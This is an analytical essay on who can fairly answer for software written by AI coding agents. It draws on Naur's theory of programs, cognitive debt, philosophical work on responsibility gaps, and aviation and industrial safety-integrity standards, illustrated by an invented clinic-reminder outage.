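# Accountability for understanding systems built by AI

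## What it means to understand a system and to answer for it

Accountability for a software system is the duty to explain its behaviour and to accept the consequences when it causes harm. Organisations have usually given this duty to people who built the system, or who worked closely enough with the builders to ask them about it. AI agents can now write, test and repair code from instructions in ordinary language, with little supervision. As a result, a company can run software that its staff requested and approved but that none of them ever understood. Someone still has to answer for that software, but it is less clear than it used to be what that person should know about it.

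In an invented example, an engineer at a firm that sells appointment software to medical clinics asks an AI agent for a service that texts patients the day before a visit. The agent writes it in an afternoon, a colleague reads through the change, a tester runs the tests, and the engineer approves it. Four months later the service overloads the firm's database, and for a day no clinic can open its diary. The firm soon finds the immediate cause. Every few minutes the service reads every appointment on record, when reading only the recent changes would seem to be enough. Nobody knows why it works that way, including the engineer, the reviewer and the tester. It may be a mistake that did no harm while the table was small. Or some clinics may enter appointments late, under old dates, and a narrower search would miss those patients. Reading only the recent changes may therefore be a safe repair,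 or it may stop the reminders for a few clinics without anyone noticing.

In *Agent responsibly*, a talk to colleagues at the hosting company Vercel, Binshtok (2026) warned of changes that look flawless and pass the tests, but whose queries scan every row in production. *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026), from the software-delivery vendor CloudBees, describes a developer, a reviewer and a tester who each pass an agent's change, though possibly none of them could explain what they approved. Both companies sell to teams that use agents, and neither source measures how often these failures happen.

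In the clinic case, the engineer is the human director, the person who sets goals and constraints for AI agents and accepts or rejects what they produce. The agent is the AI implementer, which designs, writes, tests or repairs part of a system under the director's guidance. The accountable person must answer for the system's behaviour, no matter who did the work, and could be the engineer or somebody above her.

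A failure does not by itself show a lack of understanding. Fortune (2026) reported that a coding agent used by the engineer Alexey Grigorev erased a live website, including several years of course records. Grigorev had made a mistake while setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from the duplicates it was meant to delete. He recovered the data with help from the hosting provider and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Grigorev could explain his mistake, whereas the clinic firm can't explain its own even with the faulty query on the screen.

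### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The activity can be as ordinary as deciding where to put furniture.

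On Naur's account, three abilities mark out a programmer who holds the theory of a program:

- She can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it serves. For any piece of the text she can name the activity it matches, and for any relevant activity she can point to where the program handles it.
- She can say why each part is what it is.
- She can respond constructively when someone wants the program to do something new, because she sees how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

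These abilities depend on one another. The clinic firm's engineers can read the query and state exactly what it does, but they can't connect it to any habit of the clinics, so they can't justify it or change it with any confidence. From here on, this report uses "theory of the system" in Naur's sense, to mean the knowledge that lets a person explain what a system does, say why each part is as it is, and change it soundly.

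Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one language on one machine. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of that language on a different machine, and decided to start from A's work. B's contract with A provided for the annotated program text, full documentation, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B then drafted ways of adding the extensions and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, B made no use of facilities that the existing structure already offered and the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. The members of A saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions that stayed within the design.

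Group B got the compiler it wanted with advice from group A. Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the compiler without that advice. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made that structure useless.

Naur thought the documents failed to convey the theory because changing a program well depends on noticing similarities between a new demand and what the program already handles. People recognise such similarities, he thought, much as they recognise faces or tunes, without being able to state the criteria. If so, no set of written rules could contain the whole theory. He concluded that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", though a few lines later he softened this to costly and likely to produce a different theory from the original.

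I would not rely on the drastic version, which the compiler story doesn't establish. The story is an anecdote that Naur either lived through or heard from someone who had, and it has no comparison group with, say, better documents or more time. It does show that capable and motivated people with the full text and generous documentation still proposed bad changes, which the original authors could spot immediately. That is enough to worry an organisation that plans to understand its software by keeping good records.

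Naur also said that a program lives while a team that holds its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. By this standard, the clinic firm's reminder service was dead the afternoon it went live, but nobody noticed for four months because the reminders worked.

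### Nobody held the whole

Large systems rarely had one person who understood the whole. Naur is a little unclear about who holds the theory, describing it both as the mental possession of each programmer and as something a team has. He complained that a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers didn't show how the design decisions were spread among them or how long each had worked on it. The complaint is a good one, but he didn't say what a healthy spread would look like.

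Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points to classic case studies from the 1980s in which no developer understood all of a system. In her account, software never required any one person to understand everything, only enough shared understanding across a team for people to make changes safely, coordinate and hold one another to account. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines shared understanding as the collective availability of the knowledge that a team needs for its work. Members of an effective team know where the relevant knowledge is, where the work needs it and how to apply it there, so one person can lack some of that knowledge without causing a problem if a colleague has it.

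Ten years earlier, one person at the clinic firm would have known that clinics back-date their entries, because she answered their calls. Another would have known how the database behaved under load. The programmer who wrote the reminder service might have known neither, but he would have known whom to ask, and after the failure his colleagues could have asked him to explain his reasoning. The knowledge would have been incomplete and spread across several people, but still available.

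This way of coping could fail too. People left, and sometimes only one engineer knew a crucial part. Storey lists that as a warning sign, along with the loss of what psychologists call transactive memory, a group's knowledge of who knows what. Losing transactive memory seems to me more dangerous for an accountable person, because a manager can answer for a great deal she doesn't personally understand if she can ask someone who does, but not if everyone assumes that somebody else knows.

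### What AI implementers change

Storey grants that developers have always worked with partial understanding, copying solutions from the web and using libraries they had never read. She argues that the gap in their understanding can now grow faster and is harder to see.

Part of the difficulty is the volume of changes. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, describes a platform that the company A Place for Mom built with agents from the first commit. In ten months, its team produced 3,478 proposed changes and merged 2,822 of them, an average of about thirteen each working day. The changes went through a ten-stage review by several agents, but a person who wanted to know why each change took the form it did would have had little time for anything else.

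According to Storey, the friction of producing even messy code also used to leave a developer with at least a partial model of it, and a developer who accepts an agent's version can skip building that model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described this happening to him. He had been prompting whole features into existence without reviewing how they worked, which went surprisingly well, but he then got lost in his own projects. He no longer had a firm idea of what they could do, and each new feature was harder to reason about than the last. Willison was an experienced programmer and the only person directing those projects, so neither inexperience nor poor communication between colleagues explains why he got lost.

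Understanding a system also includes knowing the reasoning behind its code. When a senior engineer leaves, some of what she understood survives in her notes and messages, and her former colleagues can usually still call her. When an AI coding session ends, the knowledge in it is "simply gone", according to one of the practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, though some teams keep the transcript. A software architect in another study compared agents' memory to a mayfly's and explained that written records of design decisions now serve the agents as much as the people. Without such records, the firm can still ask a new agent why the reminder service reads every appointment, but its fluent reply will be a guess from the code, since the new session never had access to the original reasons. Another practitioner in the review considered a confident invented reason worse than an admission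 of ignorance. I think that's right, because an accountable person who repeats the invention to an angry customer is worse off than one who says she doesn't know.

It is hard to tell how much software now goes live in this condition. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, and 81% of them linked a production incident or outage in the previous six months to AI coding tools. The survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. I would treat both numbers with caution. Undo has an interest in the result, the leaders are guessing how well their engineers understand the code, and there is no matching figure for code that people wrote, plenty of which must also have gone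 out half understood.

### Cognitive debt

The gap is usually called cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that hurried and untidy code creates later. In a blog post of 9 February 2026, Storey wrote that technical debt lies in the code and cognitive debt in developers' minds. Nine days later, Storey defined cognitive debt more precisely as the gap that builds up between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how people can change it. heise online's *Thoughtworks warns* reported that by the spring the consultancy Thoughtworks had made the term the central theme of its half-yearly survey of software techniques.

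Tavantzis and colleagues instead define cognitive debt as the difference between the understanding that a person or team has and the understanding that their present or future work on the software requires. I prefer this definition and will use it here, because every team would be deep in debt if we measured its understanding against the whole structure of a large system. Under this definition, a team might have no debt on a part it will never touch and a great deal on the part that handles payments. The drawback is that somebody must decide what the work requires. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, narrow the definition further to one person facing one task, which is convenient for experiments but leaves out the rest of the team.

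Storey's example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course she taught, where teams built products over a semester and shipped features quickly. Around week seven or eight, the team found that even simple changes broke something unexpected. The students blamed technical debt. When Storey looked into the problem with them, she found that no one on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They also hadn't written down their reasons, a related problem she calls intent debt.

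The story is vivid but weak evidence. The diagnosis is the teacher's, it covers a single team, and she acknowledges that the code may also have been messy. Nobody tested the diagnosis by giving the same code to people who understood it. The wider literature adds less support than its size suggests. The review by Tavantzis and colleagues, including Storey, covers 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners. Publication peaked in the month after her February post, and the reviewers acknowledge that many of the accounts respond to it, though they excluded those that only restated her view. They decline to estimate how common the problem is. Still, the sources describe the problem consistently, and the people describing it have little reason to make it up. They report that the code works and the tests pass, and that the gap in understanding comes to light when something breaks or has to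 change.

Several readers told Storey that all this was just bad engineering, and that clear specifications and rigorous reviews would prevent it. She agreed in principle but replied that the incentives had shifted, since producing more structure now takes so little effort that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back. The readers may well be right about the cause, but it makes little difference to whoever has to answer for the system, because a team that skipped its reviews is in the same position as one that could never have kept up with them.

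*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) ties cognitive debt more directly to responsibility. It reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 software architects and researchers at a conference in Germany in July 2026. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and only one rated their own skill in architecture as expert. The discussion produced a description of cognitive debt as the conscious or gradual acceptance of not fully understanding parts of a system one is responsible for. Unlike the other definitions, this one involves someone who has agreed to answer for part of a system and has accepted not fully understanding it.

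The same report suggests three ways this happens. People may accept a proposal because it looks plausible and the possible damage seems limited. They may consider a decision so briefly that they don't remember it. Or the agent may ask for confirmation so often that they click yes the way they dismiss cookie banners, which the researchers call "fly-by approval". These explanations are the researchers' interpretation of one conversation, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. Even so, the third should concern any firm that relies on approvals as proof that someone thought about the decision.

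The participants disagreed about how bad the debt is. Some insisted on understanding every decision. Others accepted what they didn't understand if they could limit the damage. One thought that not knowing how a component works inside doesn't reduce responsibility for it, provided the component is well contained and its properties can be measured from outside.

### Doing the work, answering for it and paying for it

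People often use the word "responsible" for three different things, and in the clinic case each applies to a different party. The AI implementer did the task of writing the query. If the firm has named its head of engineering as the person who answers for the reminder service, she is accountable. She must explain the lost day to the clinics and to her own board, see that it doesn't happen again, and accept the consequences for her position, although she never saw the query. If the firm's contracts promise the clinics compensation for outages, the firm is liable, meaning the law can make it pay. The AI implementer pays nothing, and the head of engineering probably doesn't pay the clinics either.

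When people wrote the code, the person who wrote a faulty query was usually also the first to face questions about it, so there was less need to separate doing the task from answering for it. An AI implementer can take over only the task. The participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion were firm about this. "It should never be 'the AI did it'," one of them said, then described standing up to explain one's own decision to put the code into production. A participant speaking as a lawyer wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". That remark treats accountability and punishment as inseparable, but a person can be punished even if she could not have explained anything.

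Sometimes the person most directly involved in a failure is punished for it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) reports that a developer in India was fired after deploying AI-generated code that brought down a production system, at a company that had strongly encouraged the use of AI coding tools but supervised it too little. An AI wrote the OECD's summary from press coverage, so some details may be wrong. If the summary is roughly accurate, the developer was punished for a practice that managers had promoted. Other firms may hold senior executives responsible. In CloudBees' own survey, 46% of technology leaders said that responsibility for such failures falls to the chief technology officer or the vice-president of engineering. These executives have the authority to change how the firm works, but they are also likely to be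 among the people who work least directly with the code.

Van Heesch and colleagues' participants doubted that one person could carry this responsibility for a very large system. One of them suggested two solutions: the company that supplies the AI compensates for the damage, or the organisation employs enough people to oversee the system properly. These solve different problems. A payment from the supplier would settle who bears the loss and might satisfy the clinics, but the head of engineering still wouldn't know whether she can safely narrow the query.

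## Whether a person can fairly answer for what they do not understand

Suppose the clinics ask the head of engineering why they lost a day. She replies that she never saw the query, that the engineer who approved it didn't understand it, and that an AI agent wrote it. All of this is true. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such a reply leaves anyone to blame. The case for saying that it doesn't runs roughly like this:

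1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what caused it.
2. The person who approved a system built by AI may have had neither the knowledge nor the control.
3. Nobody else had both.
4. So there may be nobody to blame.

Even if ignorance excuses the approver, it doesn't excuse anyone else, so the conclusion also depends on the claim about everybody else. The conclusion is also only about blame. The firm might still owe the clinics an explanation, a repair and some money even if nobody in it did anything wrong.

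### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name and its best-known form. He argued that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision and has alternatives to choose from. This works well for ordinary machines, because the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and uses the manual to pass control to the operator, who can then predict its behaviour. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

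Machines that learn while they operate upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias allowed in a footnote that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he thought that holding it responsible for this failure would be unjust.

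He described programmers gradually losing control. A traditional programmer writes every statement, can explain each one and answers for every error. Genetic programming is at the other extreme, with simulated evolution producing the program. A layer of machine-generated code separates the programmer from the product, and she doesn't know the exact code and can't check it for errors.

The clinic engineer is only partly in that position. She didn't know the exact code, but she or a colleague could have checked it. The AI model that wrote the query is opaque, because nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it wrote what it did. But the query is ordinary program text that stays the same until someone changes it, and Matthias said people can always find and fix the errors in ordinary programs. His argument therefore applies better to a model that makes decisions while it runs than to code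 that a model has already written.

He also argued that expert supervision is sometimes impossible for economic reasons, and this argument applies more easily to systems built by AI. The team at A Place for Mom, which merged thirteen changes every working day, could have studied any one of them closely but probably not all. This is a weaker kind of impossibility, though, because the company chose the pace.

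### Ignorance that a person could have avoided

Blame doesn't always require knowledge. A doctor who prescribes a drug without opening the patient's allergy record doesn't know that it will harm him, but most people would blame her for not looking. Philosophers call ignorance that is a person's own fault "culpable ignorance." The same reasoning applies to control, and the usual example is a drunk driver. He can't steer properly by the time of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

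A person can also be responsible for how she makes decisions. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. Similarly, an approver who accepts changes without checking them because the agent is usually right is responsible for deciding that way, even when she knows nothing about the particular change.

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven applied this to people who work inside complicated systems. Before a pilot takes over an aircraft, he should check that its systems will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody check for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he missed the check. Likewise, an engineer who agrees to answer for a service should first find out whether she will be able to.

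This reply works only if there was an earlier moment when the person could have found out and had reason to try. If the tests and the firm's records gave no sign that clinics enter appointments late, the clinic engineer's ignorance of that habit may be innocent. The reply also faces a regress. Suppose she is to blame for not finding out only if she knew at the time that she should. Then we have to look for a moment when she knowingly neglected her duty, and most everyday carelessness involves no such moment, because people get distracted, forget or make assumptions. Applied strictly, the knowledge requirement could excuse nearly every careless approval.

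The usual approach is to ask what an approver should have known by the standards of her job. That seems right, but the answer depends on someone having said what approvers are supposed to find out. Many firms that adopted coding agents quickly may never have done so.

### Standing near the controls

In 2018, Van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio examined when people have "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. They argued that a person's presence in the process is not enough. For example, a soldier whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on has hardly any control.

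They proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the facts changed. They borrowed the example of a program that could tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. Software can likewise pass its tests for reasons that won't hold in use, as the reminder service did while the appointments table was small.

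The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though the people in the organisation have, between them, the necessary knowledge and willingness to accept responsibility.

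The condition requires less than a theory of the system in Naur's sense. The head of engineering could meet it for the reminder service by learning that the service reads the whole table and could exhaust the database, and accepting that the clinics would hold her to account. She could then fairly answer for the decision to run the service, though she still couldn't justify the query or safely change it.

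A job title doesn't put anyone in a position to understand a system, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon, from its explosive power to the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software. They concluded that we can't assume commanders will manage all this just because the procedures require it. An executive named on a release form may have the same difficulty.

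*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents in complex automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009. Elish argues that blame for such failures tends to fall on a human operator who had only limited control. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The prosecutions of British sub-postmasters over the Horizon accounting software are a grave example of people being punished for a system's errors.

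Elish's idea is a warning about who tends to get blamed, and it doesn't show that every blamed operator is innocent. AIhub adds that the same people do the quiet corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for the reliability. An approver who catches nine bad changes may therefore go unnoticed until she misses the tenth.

### Whether anybody else is to blame

Even if the approver has a good excuse, someone else may not. Finding that person is hard when many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum brought it to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates and updates her argument.

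Nissenbaum follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. One barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands", which is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused what. No one person in a software company makes all the development decisions, different groups write different modules, those modules depend on other systems, and sometimes the hardware contributes to the failure. The other three barriers are that people treat "bugs" as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented, that they blame the computer, and that the software industry owns its products while disclaiming liability for them.

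All of these obstacles make it harder to find the people at fault, but none of them shows that no one is at fault. Cooper and colleagues also point out that blaming bugs can stop being a valid excuse. Once programmers have tools that catch a certain kind of error, leaving it in starts to look negligent. If an AI reviewer can easily spot a query that reads a whole table, a firm that doesn't use one may find it harder to call the failure bad luck.

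The classic problem Nissenbaum described arose because knowledge and control were scattered across many people, but a patient investigator could in principle interview them all and piece the story together. At the clinic firm, an investigator could interview all of the few people involved and still not know why the query reads every appointment.

The investigator could, however, find out who decided to work that way. Someone at the firm chose to use agents, set the pace and decided how many reviewers to employ. The firm as a whole controlled these things even if the approver didn't, and it could have known the risks. Matthias later moved in this direction, arguing in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. Blaming a company can let off every individual in it unless the investigator also identifies the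 managers who made the decisions.

Some philosophers deny that AI raises a special problem of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter published by Cambridge, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Matthias's own paper gives this some support. He imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does with many accidents. That seems acceptable because nobody could have done much better. A gap would be harder to accept at the clinic firm, which could have prevented the failure by organising the work differently.

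### Answering without being to blame

People can also take on a duty to answer along with a job. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. The actor needn't have caused the harm it answers for. An organisation may pick someone to answer because she can give explanations or because of her place in the hierarchy. Similarly, strict liability can make a firm pay without any finding of fault.

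On this view, the clinics can fairly demand an explanation and a repair from the head of engineering because she accepted a post that includes answering for the service. Her post doesn't justify calling her careless if she wasn't. However, if she took the job when twenty people wrote the software, and the company then gave most of their work to agents, she may never have accepted the duty she now has.

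Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps. In one, there is no one to blame, which was Matthias's concern. In the others, no one can explain their actions to those affected, no official can answer to the public, or no one feels and acts on a duty to prevent harm. If the clinic engineer were fired, there would be someone to blame, but the people affected would still have no explanation.

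People who argue for keeping a human in charge often quote the line "a computer can never be held accountable", which is attributed, without verification, to a 1979 IBM training document. The line usually continues that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the claim itself. He argues that when an application causes harm, the public can see the problem, press the company to change and get the application reprogrammed, which is much harder to do with a crowd of anonymous people. That is a fair point about correcting behaviour, but in his example the company takes the criticism and makes the change, so a person or an organisation still answers for the harm.

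### A division by zero

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) gives a hypothetical case simpler than the clinic failure. A developer asks a model for a feature, and the model's code contains the expression 1 / 0. The developer reads the change without close attention and approves it. During enrolment the program reaches the expression and fails, so a student can't enrol.

Camargo says that the model produced the expression and that reviewing it didn't make the developer its author. He then asks which controls should have caught the defect, who owed the student a working service, and who must restore it. He notes that each question can have a different answer. In his view, assigning responsibility requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applies, and evidence connecting the two. How much responsibility the developer bears depends on her circumstances.

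**She had time to understand.** Suppose the change was forty lines long and she had a free afternoon. Her ignorance is plainly culpable, because any programmer who read the expression properly would see the problem. She also meets the tracing condition, because she was in a position to understand both the code and her own role. She had real control and could have kept the code out, so she isn't a moral crumple zone. Even Matthias's argument gives her little defence. He called it a trivial solution to have a human expert check a machine's results and assume responsibility for them, and rejected it for a cancer-diagnosis system only because that system was meant for places with no expert, whereas here an expert was available. Those who see no special responsibility gap would treat her like anyone who carelessly reviewed a colleague's work. On Nissenbaum's account, whoever released the feature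 without a test that ran that line would also be accountable, as would the organisation if it never asked for such tests.

**She had no time.** Now suppose she had two hundred changes to approve that day, which left about two minutes for each. Missing this one is then not much of a fault, though she may be at fault if she never told anyone that her reviews had become a formality. On Matthias's reasoning, it would be unjust to blame her, but there would be a full responsibility gap only if nobody else had control, and her manager controlled the workload. If the manager knew or should have known that nobody could review at that speed, culpable ignorance applies to him instead. But if he sincerely believed the reviews worked, while the developers knew they didn't and thought that was his problem, nobody meets both requirements of the tracing condition, and there is a gap. Elish's warning applies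 to this developer because her name is on the approval. Those who look to the organisation would blame the one that set the pace, and those who see no special gap would compare her with an inspector on a production line that runs too fast.

**She was ordered to sign.** Enrolment opens in the morning. The developer tells her manager that she hasn't read the change, and he orders her to approve it anyway. None of these views implies a responsibility gap here, because the manager knew that nobody had checked the code and had the power to wait. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot or see them all shot. On one reading, responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice. The developer's position is far milder, but her manager created it in a similar way. She keeps some responsibility,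 since others will take her approval to mean that someone examined the code. How far the order excuses her depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused and on what the failure could do to other people. If the inquiry stops at her signature, the organisation has made her a crumple zone, intentionally or not, because she takes the blame for a decision her manager imposed.

In all three versions somebody has to get the student enrolled, and that duty doesn't depend on who was careless.

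Camargo also cites a study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. As the AI contributed more, people felt the code was less theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for live systems stayed comparatively stable. This is a little encouraging for organisations that need someone to take the role, though a person can be willing to answer for a system without being able to. As Camargo acknowledges, it is also weak evidence about what the same people would say after a failure.

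### What the organisation owes the accountable person

The developer does almost the same thing in each version, approving code she hasn't understood. The versions differ in whether she had the time to understand it and the authority to refuse. To hold someone accountable fairly, an organisation has to provide both.

Authority means that the approver can stop or delay a release without being punished for it. A rule like Amazon's, that a senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes, gives that engineer little control if every refusal counts against her. Time means that the number of changes waiting for approval is in proportion to the number that people can examine. If it isn't, the organisation should stop calling the approvals reviews.

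She also needs the means to understand. The division by zero is a misleadingly easy case because anyone who reads the line can see the mistake. The clinic engineer could not have learned from her query alone whether clinics enter appointments under old dates. She needed a record of the reasons, realistic data, or a colleague who knew the clinics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place part of the duty to provide such means on designers, who should not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to find out whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

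Feng, Damevski and Santos (2026) make a similar distinction between access and control in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, a paper based on a single expert panel. By access they mean being able to generate code with AI, and by control the capacity to inspect, evaluate, integrate, maintain and govern it as dependable software. A firm can buy access for its whole staff in a day, but control takes longer to build. If the firm makes someone accountable before she has that control, it should tell her so, and its managers should accept the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent.

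## Deciding which parts people must understand, and how well

No firm can give its engineers time to understand everything that AI agents write, so it has to decide where their understanding matters most. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have long had to make a similar choice about what to check most closely. They can't examine the cabin entertainment as closely as the flight controls, so they grade each piece of software by the harm its failure could cause. This grade, called the integrity level, determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

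### How aviation and heavy industry grade software

DO-178C is the main guidance document for airborne software. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a developer can use DO-178C to meet European certification rules, but should then satisfy every objective for the software's level.

According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, engineers grade an aircraft system before developing it. They work out how the system could contribute to a failure and how badly that failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard, and the severity determines the system's level. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes a scale from catastrophic failures, which could kill several people and destroy the aircraft, to failures with no effect on safety.

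An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the code does what the detailed requirements ask. For some objectives, somebody other than the developer has to do the checking. Rapita Systems, a vendor that serves avionics developers, gives these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
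| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level C has only seven fewer objectives than level B, but the number needing an independent check falls from 21 to 8. At level C the developer still does most of the work required at level B, but its own team may check far more of it. Although the general pattern is clear, published counts of the independent checks vary slightly, so a firm that has to comply should take them from the standard itself.

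IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, shows how engineers can choose a level. To protect against fire, for example, they estimate how often a fire will start, multiply by the chance that each protection fails, and compare the result with what they are willing to accept. If they find that a sprinkler system can be allowed to fail once in every hundred fires, it needs SIL 2.

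A higher level demands more thorough work. Lundteigen reproduces a table in which developers must document each step of the design at every level. The required effectiveness of that documentation rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which an independent assessor reads the main documents and questions the people involved. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the independence that the 2010 edition requires:

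| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person | |
| SIL 2 | A separate person | A separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department | A separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation | |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines a separate person as somebody with no part in the activities under assessment and no direct responsibility for them, so a colleague at the next desk could qualify. According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the stricter requirements guard against people confirming their own beliefs as well as against technical error. Intertek, which sells assessments, also warns that many firms discover the problem late, when their assessors already work inside the project team.

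The 2010 edition is the second. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, so the table above may soon be out of date. The new edition also has more detailed requirements on people's competence. It clarifies how AI fits within its scope as a class of software technology, but it mostly refers readers elsewhere for guidance, so it may offer little help with ordinary code written by an AI.

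Both schemes grade the evidence about a piece of software. A firm could meet every objective and still have nobody who can change the software well, just as Naur's group B had full documentation and still proposed bad changes. An organisation that relies on AI implementers therefore has to decide separately how well its people must understand each part.

### Three depths of understanding

Three depths are enough for most decisions:

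- Behavioural understanding is knowing what a part must do and how it behaves in use.
- Structural understanding adds the part's interfaces, invariants and failure modes. In other words, the person knows what the part exchanges with the rest of the system, what must stay true whatever happens, and how it can go wrong.
- Full understanding adds why each design choice was made and what each line does. A person with full understanding holds the theory of that part in Naur's sense.

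On the day the clinics couldn't open their diaries, an engineer with behavioural understanding of the reminder service would have known what it sends, when it runs and how much load it normally puts on the database. She could have seen that it was behaving abnormally, turned it off and told the clinics to phone the next day's patients. She might not have known what else would stop working when she switched it off.

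An engineer with structural understanding would have suspected the reminder service sooner, because she would have known that it shares a database with the diaries and reads more of it as the table grows. She could have run the service on a copy of the database, so that texts continued while the diaries recovered, and worked out which patients had missed a text. She would also have known the invariant that every patient with a visit tomorrow gets exactly one text, and could have tested a repair against it. But a faulty repair could still have passed if her test data contained no appointments entered late under old dates.

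The firm would have needed full understanding to know whether the search was wide because of late entries. An engineer with that understanding could have narrowed the query safely or explained why it had to stay as it was.

### Choosing a depth

Four questions help to decide how well people must understand each part.

How well people must understand a part should depend partly on how much harm its failure could do, including harm to people outside the firm. The assessment should start from the worst plausible failure, because a part that is usually harmless can still need full understanding if its rare failures are terrible.

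How well people must understand a part depends partly on whether the firm can undo the damage if that part fails. The firm can restore yesterday's version of a web page in minutes, but it may never recover money that a stranger has withdrawn. When a failure is reversible, behavioural understanding may be enough, because the engineer can restore the old version first and study the fault later.

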